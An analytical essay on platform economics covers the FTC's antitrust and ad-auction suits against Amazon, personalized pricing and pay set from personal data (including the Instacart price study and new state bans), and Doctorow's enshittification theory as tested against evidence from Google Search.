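Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust. A shopper who finds the same product cheaper elsewhere may feel cheated, and a store has no obvious duty to promote a bad deal. Amazon asked the court to dismiss the FTC's antitrust case, arguing that the agency had confused ordinary retail practice with anticompetitive conduct, according to RTTNews' *Federal judge sets October 2026 date for FTC's antitrust trial against Amazon*.

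Much of the dispute therefore depends on how merchants respond. The rule helps shoppers if a merchant who loses the Buy Box cuts its Amazon price to match the cheaper site, but hurts them if the merchant raises its price on the cheaper site instead. High fees make the second response more likely, because a merchant who pays Amazon 30% cannot sell a kettle that costs it $20 there for $22.22 without a loss. The same pricing rule could therefore harm shoppers at a marketplace with high fees but not at one with low fees.

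Judge John H. Chun let the case proceed in 2024 but dismissed a few of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). At that stage he had to read the allegations in the light most favorable to the government. He left Amazon's business justifications for trial, according to techyes' *Ftc amazon antitrust motion to dismiss* (2024), so his ruling is weak evidence of who will win.

Chun has since moved the trial from October 2026 to March 29, 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). He will decide the case without a jury. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that the plaintiffs say Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Both sides answered each other's main pretrial requests on November 25, 2026, and their replies are due on December 23. The trial could still be delayed. According to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade'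 Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether to keep the March date because a state judge called the planned January start of another trial, in California, unrealistic.

Shoppers are also suing Amazon on their own behalf. Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit* reports that in October 2026 a Seattle federal judge allowed part of a class action by people who say Amazon's policies made them pay more on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces. The case tests the most surprising part of the theory, that Amazon's rules raise prices for people who shop elsewhere.

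### Paid places in the search results

Fees can hurt shoppers even if prices stay the same. A shopper who searches for a kettle sees only a few of the kettles on sale, and Amazon chooses which ones come first. If it puts a worse kettle at the top because the merchant paid, shoppers buy worse kettles, and makers of better ones may have to buy ads just to keep their places. O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato call Amazon's income from paid placement an attention rent.

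Strauss and colleagues argue that such a rent can last because shoppers cannot check every product and so rely on the ranking. The traditional objection is that competition is "just a click away", so shoppers who find poor results at the top will scroll down or go to another store. The researchers reply that this assumes shoppers have perfect information and always use it rationally. They therefore propose treating a platform as dominant if it can disregard much of the information it has about products and still make a profit.

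Shoppers seem to expect a more neutral ranking. The Markup's *Amazon puts its own brands first above better rated products* (2021) reports a YouGov survey of 1,000 adults in which half expected the first non-ad result to be the cheapest, best-rated or bestselling product, and only 17% thought Amazon would put its own products first. A consultant who had worked at Amazon estimated that the first three items on the page receive 64% of clicks.

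Rock, Strauss and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Clicks*, used statistical models to relate the clicks on a product to its prominence on the page, price, ratings and relevance. More prominent products received more clicks, even when they cost more or had worse ratings. Among the top five results, of which four are typically ads, neither a higher price nor lower relevance made a significant difference to clicks. The researchers conclude that shoppers "satisfice", meaning that they accept something good enough near the top instead of searching for the best product.

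The study found a correlation, some of which could exist because clicks affect rank. Amazon ranks products partly by its estimate of how likely shoppers are to click them, so a popular product can be at the top because people click it. An experiment that ordered the results at random would separate the effect of rank on clicks from the effect of clicks on rank. The finding about the top five is harder to explain away, though a shopper might choose a more expensive product for a feature the researchers did not measure.

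Cory Doctorow, who draws on this group's research, has spread more striking figures. He writes that the first result of an Amazon search costs 29% more than the best match, which is on average 17 places further down. These figures depend on how one defines the best match, since two kettles can differ in ways that justify a higher price. They are also easy to confuse with the group's finding that the most-clicked sponsored products were 17% more expensive, which compares products people clicked rather than positions on the page. Doctorow's older figure of about $38 billion a year for paid placement matches the $37.7 billion that Strauss and colleagues give for Amazon's whole advertising business, which has grown a great deal since.

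UC Riverside's *Online consumers shy away from sponsored product listings* describes a study in which people were suspicious of sponsored listings and often preferred unpaid ones high on the page. Such shoppers avoid part of the harm, but ads at the top still push down the listings they prefer.

The FTC's 2023 complaint contains more direct evidence of what Amazon's managers knew. They called irrelevant ads "defects", and the FTC alleges that Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told them to accept more defects because the additional ad revenue was worth billions. Executives acknowledged internally that this harmed consumers. If the complaint quotes them fairly, the quotations support the design claim for this one decision, though they don't measure what shoppers lost.

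Ads also help new products reach shoppers when a search engine favors established ones. Amazon gives the example of people who searched for USB cables to charge their phones. The results showed popular cables that had been on sale for years, and ads let the makers of portable chargers reach those shoppers before their products ranked well. Without ads, a new product may never rank high enough to get the sales it needs to move up.

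Yu (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, weighed the two effects against each other. Yu built a model of shoppers, merchants and the platform from data on Amazon searches, purchases and ad bids, and used it to simulate a marketplace without ads. In the simulation, shoppers and merchants could both be better off without ads if Amazon kept its commission the same, but they would be worse off if Amazon reset the commission to the level that suited Amazon best.

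This result comes from a simulation, so it depends on how well the model captures Amazon's behavior. It does show a weakness in proposals that target one charge at a time. A ban on search ads would remove the attention rent but leave Amazon with the power that made the rent possible. Critics also cannot use ad revenue to measure what shoppers would gain if the ads disappeared.

### The suit over Amazon's ad auctions

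On August 31, 2026, the FTC and 22 states filed a separate suit over how Amazon sets the price of its search ads. They accuse Amazon of deceiving and unfairly treating the merchants and brands that buy the ads. Because this is a consumer-protection case, the plaintiffs do not have to prove a monopoly.

For years, Amazon told advertisers that it ran "second-price" auctions, in which the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Value Added Resource's *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges* reproduces an example from the complaint in which three merchants bid 75, 60 and 45 cents for a click, and the highest bidder wins and pays about 61 cents.

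The plaintiffs allege that in 2019 Amazon added a step to the auctions for Sponsored Products, its main type of search ad. After an auction had produced a winner and a price, Amazon calculated a "soft reserve", its own estimate of what the place was worth. Suppose the winner bid 75 cents and no other merchant bid more than 60. If the soft reserve is 70 cents, the winner pays 70. If it is 90 cents, the winner pays its full bid of 75. The soft reserve changes the price but not which merchant gets the place. By contrast, a seller sets an ordinary reserve price before the auction, and a bid below it cannot win.

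Winners of Amazon's ad auctions paid their full bid on 4% of clicks in a five-week period in autumn 2020, 70% in 2022, between 52% and 64% during five weeks of autumn 2023, and about 79% by 2024, according to complaint figures in PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon*. The plaintiffs conclude that Amazon had in effect turned its second-price auction into a first-price auction, in which winners pay what they bid. The FTC quotes an internal document describing the soft reserve as an "invented auction participant".

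People bid differently under the two rules. In a second-price auction, a merchant for whom a click is worth 75 cents can safely bid 75 cents, since the runner-up's bid will determine the price. In a first-price auction, the same merchant would bid less and try to find the lowest amount that still wins. A merchant who mistakes a first-price auction for a second-price one will bid too much.

PPC Land recounts a February 2024 exchange that the plaintiffs rely on. An advertiser's chief executive asked the head of Amazon Ads whether a $5 bid would cost $5 if competitors were bidding between $1.50 and $2. Amazon answered with a general account of second-price auctions, in which a $2 bid beats a $1 bid and costs $1.01. The chief executive wrote back that he had now bid $5 on every keyword.

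Advertisers could not easily check what they were paying for. Amazon reports costs by keyword, not by click, and automated tools change many of the bids. In December 2021, prices jumped after Amazon loosened its limit on the surcharges, and more than 20 agencies and advertisers complained. Amazon's staff drafted a reply that attributed the increase to Black Friday and Cyber Monday.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sues Amazon for Deceptive Digital Advertising Sales* (2026) puts the surcharges at more than $20 billion and Amazon's advertising revenue at over $68 billion a year. Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%* reports that in November the plaintiffs added a claim that Amazon had secretly raised ad prices by as much as 250%. The alleged purpose was to raise worldwide revenue by $87 million, a tiny part of the total, so the intended effect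 was smaller than the 250% figure suggests.

Amazon denies that it deceived or harmed anyone. It says that reserve prices are common in the industry, and that since 2018 the page where advertisers set their bids has described a bid as the most they could pay. It also says that the outdated training materials reached very few people; advertisers completed three of the disputed courses only 779 times in total.

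Amazon also points out that about 92% of the Sponsored Products ads it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid. This is good evidence that Amazon does not simply sell places to the highest bidder, but it does not address the FTC's complaint about price. Auctions that take relevance into account often pass over the highest bid, as when a $1 bid beat a $2 bid in the earlier web ad example. The winning advertiser can still pay far more than it needed to beat the runner-up.

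Amazon's estimate that advertisers saved more than $8 billion from 2021 to 2025 has the same limitation. The company compares its auction with one that ranks ads by bid alone. The FTC compares the final price with the price Amazon's own auction had calculated before the surcharge. As PPC Land notes, both calculations could be correct, but only the FTC's comparison uses the price Amazon had described to advertisers.

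Amazon's own figures suggest that advertisers were paying about twice as large a share of their bids in 2024 as in 2019, which is roughly what the FTC alleges. Amazon reports that the average winning bid fell by half over that period, while the average cost per click stayed flat after inflation. Its strongest evidence is that the cost per click stayed flat while the share of clicks that led to a purchase rose by 24% from 2021 to 2025, so advertisers were apparently getting more for their money.

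Amazon says that better predictions let more relevant ads win with lower bids, so good ad placements were selling for less than they were worth, and the soft reserve corrected this. If so, Amazon kept savings that its advertisers would otherwise have had. It may reasonably want a share of the gains from an improvement it paid for, but it could have asked for that share openly. The FTC quotes Amazon staff who feared that advertisers would lower their bids if they knew about the soft reserve.

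Amazon argues that advertisers would not have bid less, because they adjust their bids to results and give little attention to descriptions of auctions. It adds that nobody, including Amazon, can predict a reserve price in advance. Dina (2026) treats this as a concession in *Amazon's answer to the FTC is that the auction is unknowable*. The argument also misses the FTC's point, since knowing that it would usually pay its full bid would be enough for an advertiser to bid less, even if it couldn't predict each reserve.

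It is unclear how much of the surcharge shoppers paid. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said advertisers largely passed the higher costs on to consumers. Amazon replies that the plaintiffs themselves assume in their damages model that advertisers passed on none of these costs, and that any refunds would go to advertisers. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because a merchant who recovered a surcharge through higher prices did not bear it. In the kettle market, shoppers would have paid most of the surcharge, and a refund to the merchants would return nothing to shoppers.

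## Prices and pay set from personal data

Marketplace fees that raise a price usually raise it for every shopper, but personalized pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, can raise it for just one. The data it uses often comes from the same tracking that advertisers use. A seller that knew the most each customer would pay could charge exactly that, leaving no consumer surplus. Shoppers can't easily tell whether their prices are personalized, because they rarely see one another's prices and prices can differ for other reasons.

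### Why two shoppers may see different prices

The economist Brian Albrecht (2025), in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination*, complains that public debate treats several different pricing practices as one. One is the random price test, in which a store shows some shoppers eggs at $3.99 and others the same eggs at $4.79 to learn how many sales it loses at the higher price. The store assigns these prices at random, so it needs no information about the shopper. Stores may also vary prices at random to make it harder for rivals to undercut them, since a rival that knows a store always charges $5 can charge $4.99.

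Other prices move with demand. Uber raises fares after a concert, partly to attract more drivers, and the increase depends on conditions in the area, not on who is asking for a ride. Group discounts do depend on the buyer. Spotify charges students $5.99 a month and most other subscribers $11.99, because students are generally willing to pay less. But Spotify publishes the rule, including what students have to prove. With a personalized price, the buyer may not know the rule, the data behind it, or even that other people are paying a different price.

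These practices can overlap. A seller that wants to personalize prices first has to learn how different people respond to them, and a random test is a good way to find out. A restaurant might offer an early-bird discount because few people eat at that hour or because it wants to attract retired people who watch their spending, and it could easily have both reasons.

### What buyers gain or lose

Suppose four people value a product at $10, $9, $5 and $4, and it costs nothing to make. If the seller has to charge everyone the same, its best price is $9. Two people buy and the seller takes in $18, compared with $16 if it charged $4 and sold to all four. The person who values the product at $10 gains $1, and the other three gain nothing.

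Now suppose the seller can separate the two buyers willing to pay the most from the other two, perhaps because the other two have student cards. It charges the first group $9 and the second $4, and everyone buys. If it knows the most each person would pay, it can charge each of the four that amount.

| Pricing | Prices | Sales | Seller's income | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price | $9 | 2 | $18 | $1 |
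| Two groups | $9 and $4 | 4 | $26 | $2 |
| A price for each person | $10, $9, $5 and $4 | 4 | $28 | $0 |

Defenders of personalized pricing say it increases sales. The American Action Forum, a think tank, argues in *What the FTC Should Want to Know About Surveillance Pricing* that individual prices can make a market more efficient, because a seller with a single price turns away people who would have paid more than the product costs to make. In the paper's example, $9 of the seller's extra $10 comes from two people who would not have bought at a single price, and the other $1 comes from someone who was already buying.

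One more customer reverses this result. If a fifth person also values the product at $4, the best single price becomes $4, because five sales at that price bring in $20 and two sales at $9 bring in $18. All five people buy, and together they gain $12. If the seller then charges $9 to the two people who value the product most and $4 to everyone else, its income rises to $30 and consumer surplus drops to $2. The seller makes no extra sales, so the additional $10 comes entirely from the two people who used to pay $4 and now pay $9.

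So the effect on buyers depends on what the single price would have been, and estimating that requires evidence from a real market. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra of the University of Chicago, reports two experiments at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs. In the first, the company quoted random prices to new customers, and the researchers used the responses to predict how sensitive each kind of customer was to price. They then tested personalized prices in the second.

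Personalization raised expected profit by 19% over the best single price. More than 60% of customers were better off because their personal price was below the best single price, but total consumer surplus fell because a minority lost more than the majority gained. Dubé and Misra add that consumers' overall welfare could rise under some measures of fairness that give more weight to those who have least.

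The 60% of customers who "benefit" in the study pay less than they would under the most profitable single price, but that may still be more than the $99 a month ZipRecruiter had been charging. The $99 price was so low that moving everyone to the most profitable single price would have raised profit by 55%. The customers were also businesses, and an employer hiring a bookkeeper may respond to prices quite differently from a family buying food.

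Albrecht adds that competition can improve the outcome for buyers, since sellers compete hardest for the customers most likely to leave. In his theoretical work, personalized prices among competing firms can give consumers the largest possible surplus, provided they can switch to another seller.

Cory Doctorow raises a different objection, that money taken by one seller is lost to others. The table treats each purchase separately, but people pay for everything out of the same income, so a person charged $10 instead of $9 has a dollar less to spend at the next shop. The seller's owners can spend that dollar, but they probably won't spend it at the same shops. Doctorow's point shows that other businesses have a stake in personalized pricing and that a study of one seller's customers can miss some of the losers, though it doesn't prove that the practice makes society poorer.

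### How urgency becomes a price

Albrecht quotes another economist, Alexander MacKay, who says that many pricing strategies charge more to people who are less sensitive to price, and that these people may have higher incomes. If so, personalized prices would often favor the poor. But people can also be insensitive to price because they are in a hurry or have no alternative. According to Willkie's *FTC seeks public comment on its proposed policy on personalized pricing* (2026), the FTC's examples include someone traveling to a funeral, a diner who cannot leave home and a passenger with no rival ride app, none of whom need be rich. Unlike a student discount, charging these people more because they are stuck extracts value in the sense used here, since the seller profits from their lack of options.

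Early findings by FTC staff (2025) describe how software might detect such situations. The staff studied documents from six companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, that supply pricing tools or advice to other businesses. In one example, a shopper orders infant formula and chooses fast delivery, and the software infers that the shopper is a rushed parent who may not compare prices. A store could then charge the parent more, or it could keep its prices the same and put the more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the parent's search results.

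A store can also personalize prices by withholding discounts. The staff describe a pharmacy that leaves its regular customers out of a promotion because they will probably buy anyway, and sends discount codes to people who seem likely to stop shopping there. The regulars pay more for the same medicine, though its listed price has not changed.

The personal data used to set prices can be quite intimate. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Releases Initial Findings on Surveillance Pricing Study* lists mouse movements, products left in an online cart, and guesses about whether someone is an impulse shopper or qualifies for food assistance. Through that last guess, income could affect a price in either direction. A store might offer a poorer shopper a discount to win the sale, or might charge more if it concludes that someone without a car will not go elsewhere.

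The FTC said that the companies had at least 250 clients, from grocery stores to clothing retailers. It did not say how many of those clients set individual prices, and some of the suppliers denied that their tools did so. The examples of the rushed parent and the pharmacy were hypothetical. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to publishing "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings". He was right that the evidence is limited, since it shows what the tools can do but very little about what anyone paid. But when he became the agency's chairman days later, he closed the public comment period more than two months early, which did nothing to supply the missing evidence.

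Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, describes some reported cases. A San Francisco news outlet found that hotel websites quoted its reporter lower prices for the same New York rooms when the browser appeared to be in Phoenix or the Midwest. New York's city council cited a whistleblower who said a large ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low, since they might not otherwise get home. The hotel prices are easy to check but depend only on location. The battery claim is much closer to what critics fear, but it rests on one person's account.

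### The Instacart study

The largest public test so far was of Instacart, an app for ordering groceries from stores such as Safeway and Costco. In December 2025 Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank that wants tighter rules on pricing, published *Same Cart, Different Price* with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organization. They had recruited 437 people that September for five tests, each at a different Safeway or Target store. Participants added the same 18 to 20 products to their carts at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices. Many submissions were incomplete or showed the wrong product, so the researchers analyzed only 193.

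About three-quarters of the products appeared at more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. When a product's price varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gaps reached 23%. Whole baskets varied less, by about 7%, partly because a shopper with a high price for one product could have a low price for another.

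The study's most quoted figure is a possible cost of $1,200 a year. Groundwork started from Instacart's own estimate that groceries cost $363 per person per month and applied the 7% to a household of four:

> $363 × 4 people × 12 months × 7% ≈ $1,220 a year

The $1,200 figure is close to an upper limit. In the five stores, the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive basket ranged from about 4.5% to 8.4%, so 7% is roughly the difference between the luckiest and the unluckiest shopper. A household would lose $1,200 only if it bought all its groceries through Instacart and landed in the most expensive group every time, compared with a household that always landed in the cheapest. If chance decides who pays more in each test, most families would pay close to the average.

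Instacart told the researchers that the price differences came from short, randomized tests run by ten retailers, that the tests used no personal or demographic data, and that most customers saw the standard price. Albrecht thinks the study's data fit this explanation. The researchers had looked for links between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income and, at the Target stores, past use of Instacart, and found none that were statistically meaningful.

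Groundwork stressed that shoppers fell into distinct groups, and that everyone in a group saw the same price for every product. A random test would produce the same pattern if it assigned each shopper to one of a few price lists. One shopper whose basket was in the cheapest group also saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots, which is hard to explain if software had marked that person to be charged more or less. Still, 193 people in five stores are too few to reveal a small effect, and the researchers could not see what else Instacart knew about them. The study doesn't rule out personalized pricing, but it gives no reason to think that Instacart was doing it.

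Other parts of Instacart's answer were weaker. The company said that retailers set their own prices on its app, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added its own charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be. The study also found ketchup on sale to everyone for $4.99, but the "original" price shown ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. Some shoppers seemed to be getting a bigger discount than others, though all paid the same price. If those original prices were fictitious, Instacart was misleading shoppers, whether or not it used their personal data.

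Albrecht also defends the tests themselves, arguing that shoppers do better with prices that vary at random than with a fixed price at the same average, because they can buy more when the price is low and less when it is high. For example, a household that would buy 10 − *P* boxes of cereal a year at a price of *P* dollars buys five boxes at a steady $5 and has a consumer surplus of $12.50. Its surplus is $18 at $4 and $8 at $6, so if those two prices are equally likely, its average surplus is $13.

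The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the average price stays the same. Stores run these tests to find more profitable prices, which they can keep charging after the test ends. Instacart advertised that its software could raise a grocer's sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. Some of that profit could come from higher prices. Albrecht also acknowledges that his argument leaves out people's dislike of uncertainty, which may matter a good deal to a family on a tight budget.

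Instacart has since stopped the tests because of a public backlash, according to *Groundwork's President and CEO Reacts to FTC's New Personalized Pricing Enforcement Proposal* (2026), which also says that the FTC opened an investigation. The company agreed to a $60 million settlement with the FTC that same December, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *FTC weighs rules on grocery delivery fees pricing transparency* (2026). That settlement was over practices other than the price tests. MyChesCo's *FTC Unleashes Broad Crackdown on Subscriptions, Data Security, and Labor Abuses* lists the allegations as false claims of free delivery, hidden service fees, obscured refund options and memberships that customers had not agreed to.

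### Pay offers

A company that sets pay from personal data looks for the least a worker will accept. Suppose each delivery is worth $22 to an app before it pays the driver. The app has two orders and two drivers, one who would accept $8 and one who would accept no less than $14. If it has to offer both the same rate, it pays each $14 and keeps $16 in total. If it can tell the drivers apart, it pays them $8 and $14 and keeps $22. The app gains the $6 that the first driver loses, and the same two orders are delivered either way.

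Personal offers can also create work. If each delivery were worth only $18, an app with a single rate would earn the most by paying $8 and leaving one order undelivered. With personal offers, it would pay the second driver $14 and deliver both. But each driver would earn only the minimum they would accept.

The app can estimate the lowest pay a driver will accept from the driver's behavior. Someone who accepts nearly every offer might also accept lower ones. Information about debts or an upcoming rent payment would help too, because people who need money today are less able to wait for a better job. Low income would then reduce pay, so the argument that personalized prices tend to help the poor doesn't apply to wages.

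There is good evidence that algorithms have changed what drivers earn, but much less evidence that personal data is the reason. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns et al., 2025) analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain, before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing there. Afterwards, drivers' pay fell, Uber's share of fares rose, and drivers spent longer waiting for jobs. Their earnings also became less predictable and more unequal.

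A comparison over time can reflect other changes, such as more drivers competing for the same passengers. Pay could also become more unequal because some drivers work in better places or at better hours. So the study supports the distribution claim only for Uber, whose share grew as drivers' pay shrank. It does not show that Uber offered two drivers different pay because of what it knew about them.

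In the United States, the FTC (2026) opened an inquiry on October 28, 2026 into prices and pay set from personal data. The nine companies that received orders are Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The agency suspects that formulas for drivers' pay may depend on how drivers use their phones and which offers they have accepted. It has not accused any of the companies of breaking the law. Ferguson, who dissented from the earlier staff findings, now wants to know whether companies look for "the lowest price they think an individual worker will accept", as Smalley (2026) paraphrases him in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to explain the data and tools it uses, so the first answers should arrive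 in mid-December.

### Disclosure rules and bans

New York State took the lightest approach. Since 2025, it has required many businesses that set prices from personal data to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Groundwork points out in its study that the notice doesn't show which data the seller used or whether the data raised or lowered the price.

The FTC's proposal of August 19, 2026, also relies on disclosure. In the draft policy statement, the FTC warns that businesses may break existing law if they don't tell people how they use personal data to set a price. Ferguson said the agency has no power to ban the practice in all circumstances. The proposal passed 2–0, and the public had until September 25 to comment, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The statement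 was still a draft in mid-November.

The FTC expects that informed shoppers could protect themselves by hiding their location, browsing privately or going to another store. Groundwork's president, Lindsay Owens, replied that "a disclosed price can still be an unfair one". Her objection is strongest when the buyer has no alternative. For example, a passenger with a dying phone and only one ride app gains little from learning why the fare is high.

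The House Oversight Committee's *Letter to FTC Ferguson 9.9.2026* (2026) reports that several companies in the committee's investigation hold patents on technology that tracks shoppers' behavior, demographics and purchases. A patent shows that a company has thought of a method, though many companies never use what they patent.

Maryland went further and banned large food stores and food delivery services from using personal data to set a higher price for food that is exempt from sales tax, which includes most groceries. The law took effect on October 1, 2026, and is the first of its kind for the food industry, according to *Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing* (Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues, 2026). The law's term for this practice is "dynamic pricing", though that usually means prices that change with demand.

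The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) describes the limits of the state's law. The law exempts stores smaller than 15,000 square feet, promotional offers, loyalty programs, subscriptions, and prices for which a customer agreed to share data. Fines can reach $10,000 for a violation and $25,000 for a repeat violation, but the attorney general must first give a company 45 days to correct the problem, and shoppers cannot sue under the law.

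The exemption for promotions could let sellers keep charging personalized prices. The seller in the four-buyer example could set a list price of $10 for everyone and send three of the buyers coupons for $1, $5 and $6. They would pay $9, $5 and $4, as in the last row of the table, and the seller could say it had only given discounts. Whether Maryland would accept this argument is untested. The law also wouldn't cover price tests like Instacart's if, as the company says, they were random and used no personal data.

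Smalley reports that New Jersey and Connecticut have similar bans and that Seattle adopted one in October 2026. New York City's council passed its own on November 12, by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation and exceptions for genuine discounts and loyalty programs. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the bill but had not signed it as of November 14, and it would take effect a year after becoming law, according to *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026).

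New York legislators passed a statewide ban on surveillance pricing in June but did not ban digital price tags (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban 'surveillance pricing,' but digital price tags survive*). By mid-November, Governor Kathy Hochul had still not signed the bill, and its supporters feared that she would weaken it through amendments.

Lawmakers have focused less on pay than on prices. Maryland's law covers only what shoppers are charged. A federal bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in July 2025 would ban using people's personal data to set their individual prices or wages, and would let people sue. Colorado legislators proposed a similar ban on both, but its sponsors withdrew it after strong opposition from industry.

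## Lock-in and why services may get worse

A ride app can overcharge stranded passengers because they have no other way home. Many technology users are in a milder version of that position for years, because moving to a rival would take money or time, or mean losing data and contacts. Economists call these burdens switching costs. Users are locked in when switching costs are high enough to keep them with a worse or more expensive service. NPR's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* gives three examples: people who leave Facebook have to persuade their friends to leave too, Amazon Prime members have already paid for delivery, and people who buy Amazon's e-books can't take them to another store.

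### Doctorow's three stages

Cory Doctorow coined the word "enshittification" for the way he thinks online platforms decay once their users are locked in. *Cory Doctorow on how we lost the internet* (Edge, 2025) reports a talk in which he used Google Search as an example to explain the three stages of this decay.

At first, a platform treats its users well while making it harder for them to leave. Google showed few ads and spent heavily on engineering, but it also paid browser makers, phone makers and carriers to make it their default search engine. Once users are unlikely to leave, the platform worsens the service for them in order to please its business customers. Google gave ads more of the results page and labeled them less clearly, and advertisers and publishers came to depend on it. Finally, the platform takes more from its business customers too, leaving both groups only enough value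 to keep them from leaving.

Doctorow dates the worst of this to 2019. Google already handled about 90% of the world's searches and could not grow much by winning new users, so in his account it made its results less accurate. People then had to search two or three times and saw more ads. He also accuses Google of colluding with Meta to pay publishers less and charge advertisers more, though in 2022 a federal judge dismissed that claim from a lawsuit brought by a group of states.

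This theory always requires switching costs, because users would otherwise leave. Doctorow adds market concentration, because a few large companies can easily avoid competing on price. He also adds weak regulation, which he blames largely on those companies' influence over governments. In his talk, he named two other restraints that he thinks have failed. One is interoperability, the ability of one company's product to work with another's. The other is the power of skilled employees to refuse to make a product worse, which he says they lost in the mass layoffs that began in 2023.

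In *The enshittification multiverse* (Pluralistic, April 2026), Doctorow extended the term "enshittification" beyond digital platforms and gave it a stricter definition. It now requires someone to deliberately reduce other people's choices, then use the resulting lock-in to benefit at their expense. Bargaining hard from a strong position does not count. For example, an airport shop that charges $12 for a Coke is not enshittifying anything, because it didn't put up the security checkpoint that keeps travelers from shopping elsewhere.

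The new definition is a version of the design claim, and it is much harder to prove than the popular meaning of the word, which covers almost any product that has gotten worse. A critic must show that the service got worse and that its owner had first restricted people's choices with this purpose.

### A service that costs $40 to leave

Economists have a good reply to the simple version of this theory. Suppose a service costs $100 per user each year to provide, including the return its owner needs to stay in business. Users keep it for two years, and each would lose time and data worth $40 by switching to a rival. If a rival offers the same service for $100 in the second year, switching would cost a user $140 in total, so the current provider can charge up to $140.

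But every provider can see that a new user will bring in an extra $40 in year two. If they compete for new users, they will cut the first-year price until that extra profit is gone:

> first-year price = $100 − $40 = $60
>
> two-year total = $60 + $140 = $200

A user who pays $60 in the early stage and $140 in the later one pays exactly what the service costs overall. The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer call this pattern "bargains-then-ripoffs". If this pattern describes a market well, the generous early stage and the greedy later one are parts of the same deal, and a user who complains about the $140 is overlooking the earlier discount.

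The reply depends on real competition for new users. If there are few rivals and no company has to offer a discount, the first year costs $100 and the total rises to $240, of which the additional $40 is rent. Doctorow alleges that Amazon and Uber meant their early bargains to drive competitors out of business. If he is right, early users got the $60 price, but later users pay $140 without ever having had the bargain.

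Free services also cannot easily lower their price below zero. If a service cost $10 a year to provide and cost users $40 to leave, competition would push the first-year price to −$30, so the provider would have to pay people to join. Google did pay for new users, but most of the money went to Apple and other companies that controlled the default setting. Companies can therefore compete hard for users without the users receiving the discount.

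The two-year total also doesn't show that people who don't foresee the increase can end up worse off than if they had never joined. Someone who values the service at $90 a year joins at $60 and gains $30. In the second year, staying would mean paying $140, a loss of $50, so the user pays the $40 cost of leaving instead and ends up $10 worse off overall. A user who had foreseen the increase would not have joined.

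Quality cuts are even harder to defend. A price above $140 drives users away, but a provider can keep its price the same and reduce the service's value by more than $40 if users don't notice. Suppose it saves $20 per user through cuts that make the service worth $50 less to each of them. Even if competition forces it to return the whole $20 through a lower first-year price, each user loses $30.

### Did Google Search get worse?

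There is some evidence that Google Search got worse for product reviews. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Janek Bevendorff and colleagues tracked the results of 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Pages near the top tended to have more affiliate links, which pay the page's owner when a reader buys something, and to show signs of poorer writing. Google's updates reduced the spam, but often only temporarily.

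The study only weakly supports Doctorow, though. All three search engines had the problem, including two with no monopoly to exploit, and Google's results had improved somewhat by the end of the year. Websites that try to trick search engines are a simpler explanation than Google deciding to make its product worse. The study also began after 2019, so it can't show whether quality fell that year.

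Doctorow relies on internal documents from the US government's search case. In emails from early 2019, Ben Gomes, who then ran Google Search, resisted pressure to increase the number of searches. He wrote that Google could easily increase them in ways that hurt users, such as turning off spelling correction, and argued against doing that. In 2020, Google put its head of advertising in charge of search as well. The emails show that managers understood the temptation and that at least one of them felt pressure from the advertising side. They don't show that Google gave in, and the company denies that its advertising business affects its unpaid results.

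In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in search text ads through exclusive deals with companies such as Apple and Mozilla. His opinion cites a 2020 Google study that found it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. This is strong evidence that Google could lower search quality with little financial risk, though Mehta also described Google as the best search engine in the industry.

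Mehta's findings about advertisers fit Doctorow's last stage better. The U.S. Department of Justice's courtroom slides, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, quote his finding that Google charged more for text ads than it could have under competition. He also found that the ads product had gotten worse, because Google gave advertisers less information about the searches they were paying for and stopped letting them opt out of keyword matching.

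Switching costs are less clearly the reason people stay on Google, since anyone can change search engines in a minute. Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested this in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), an experiment with desktop users. When they made Google users choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. When they paid people to use Bing for two weeks, 33% of those who accepted wanted to keep it afterwards. Many people whose default they changed to Bing never switched back.

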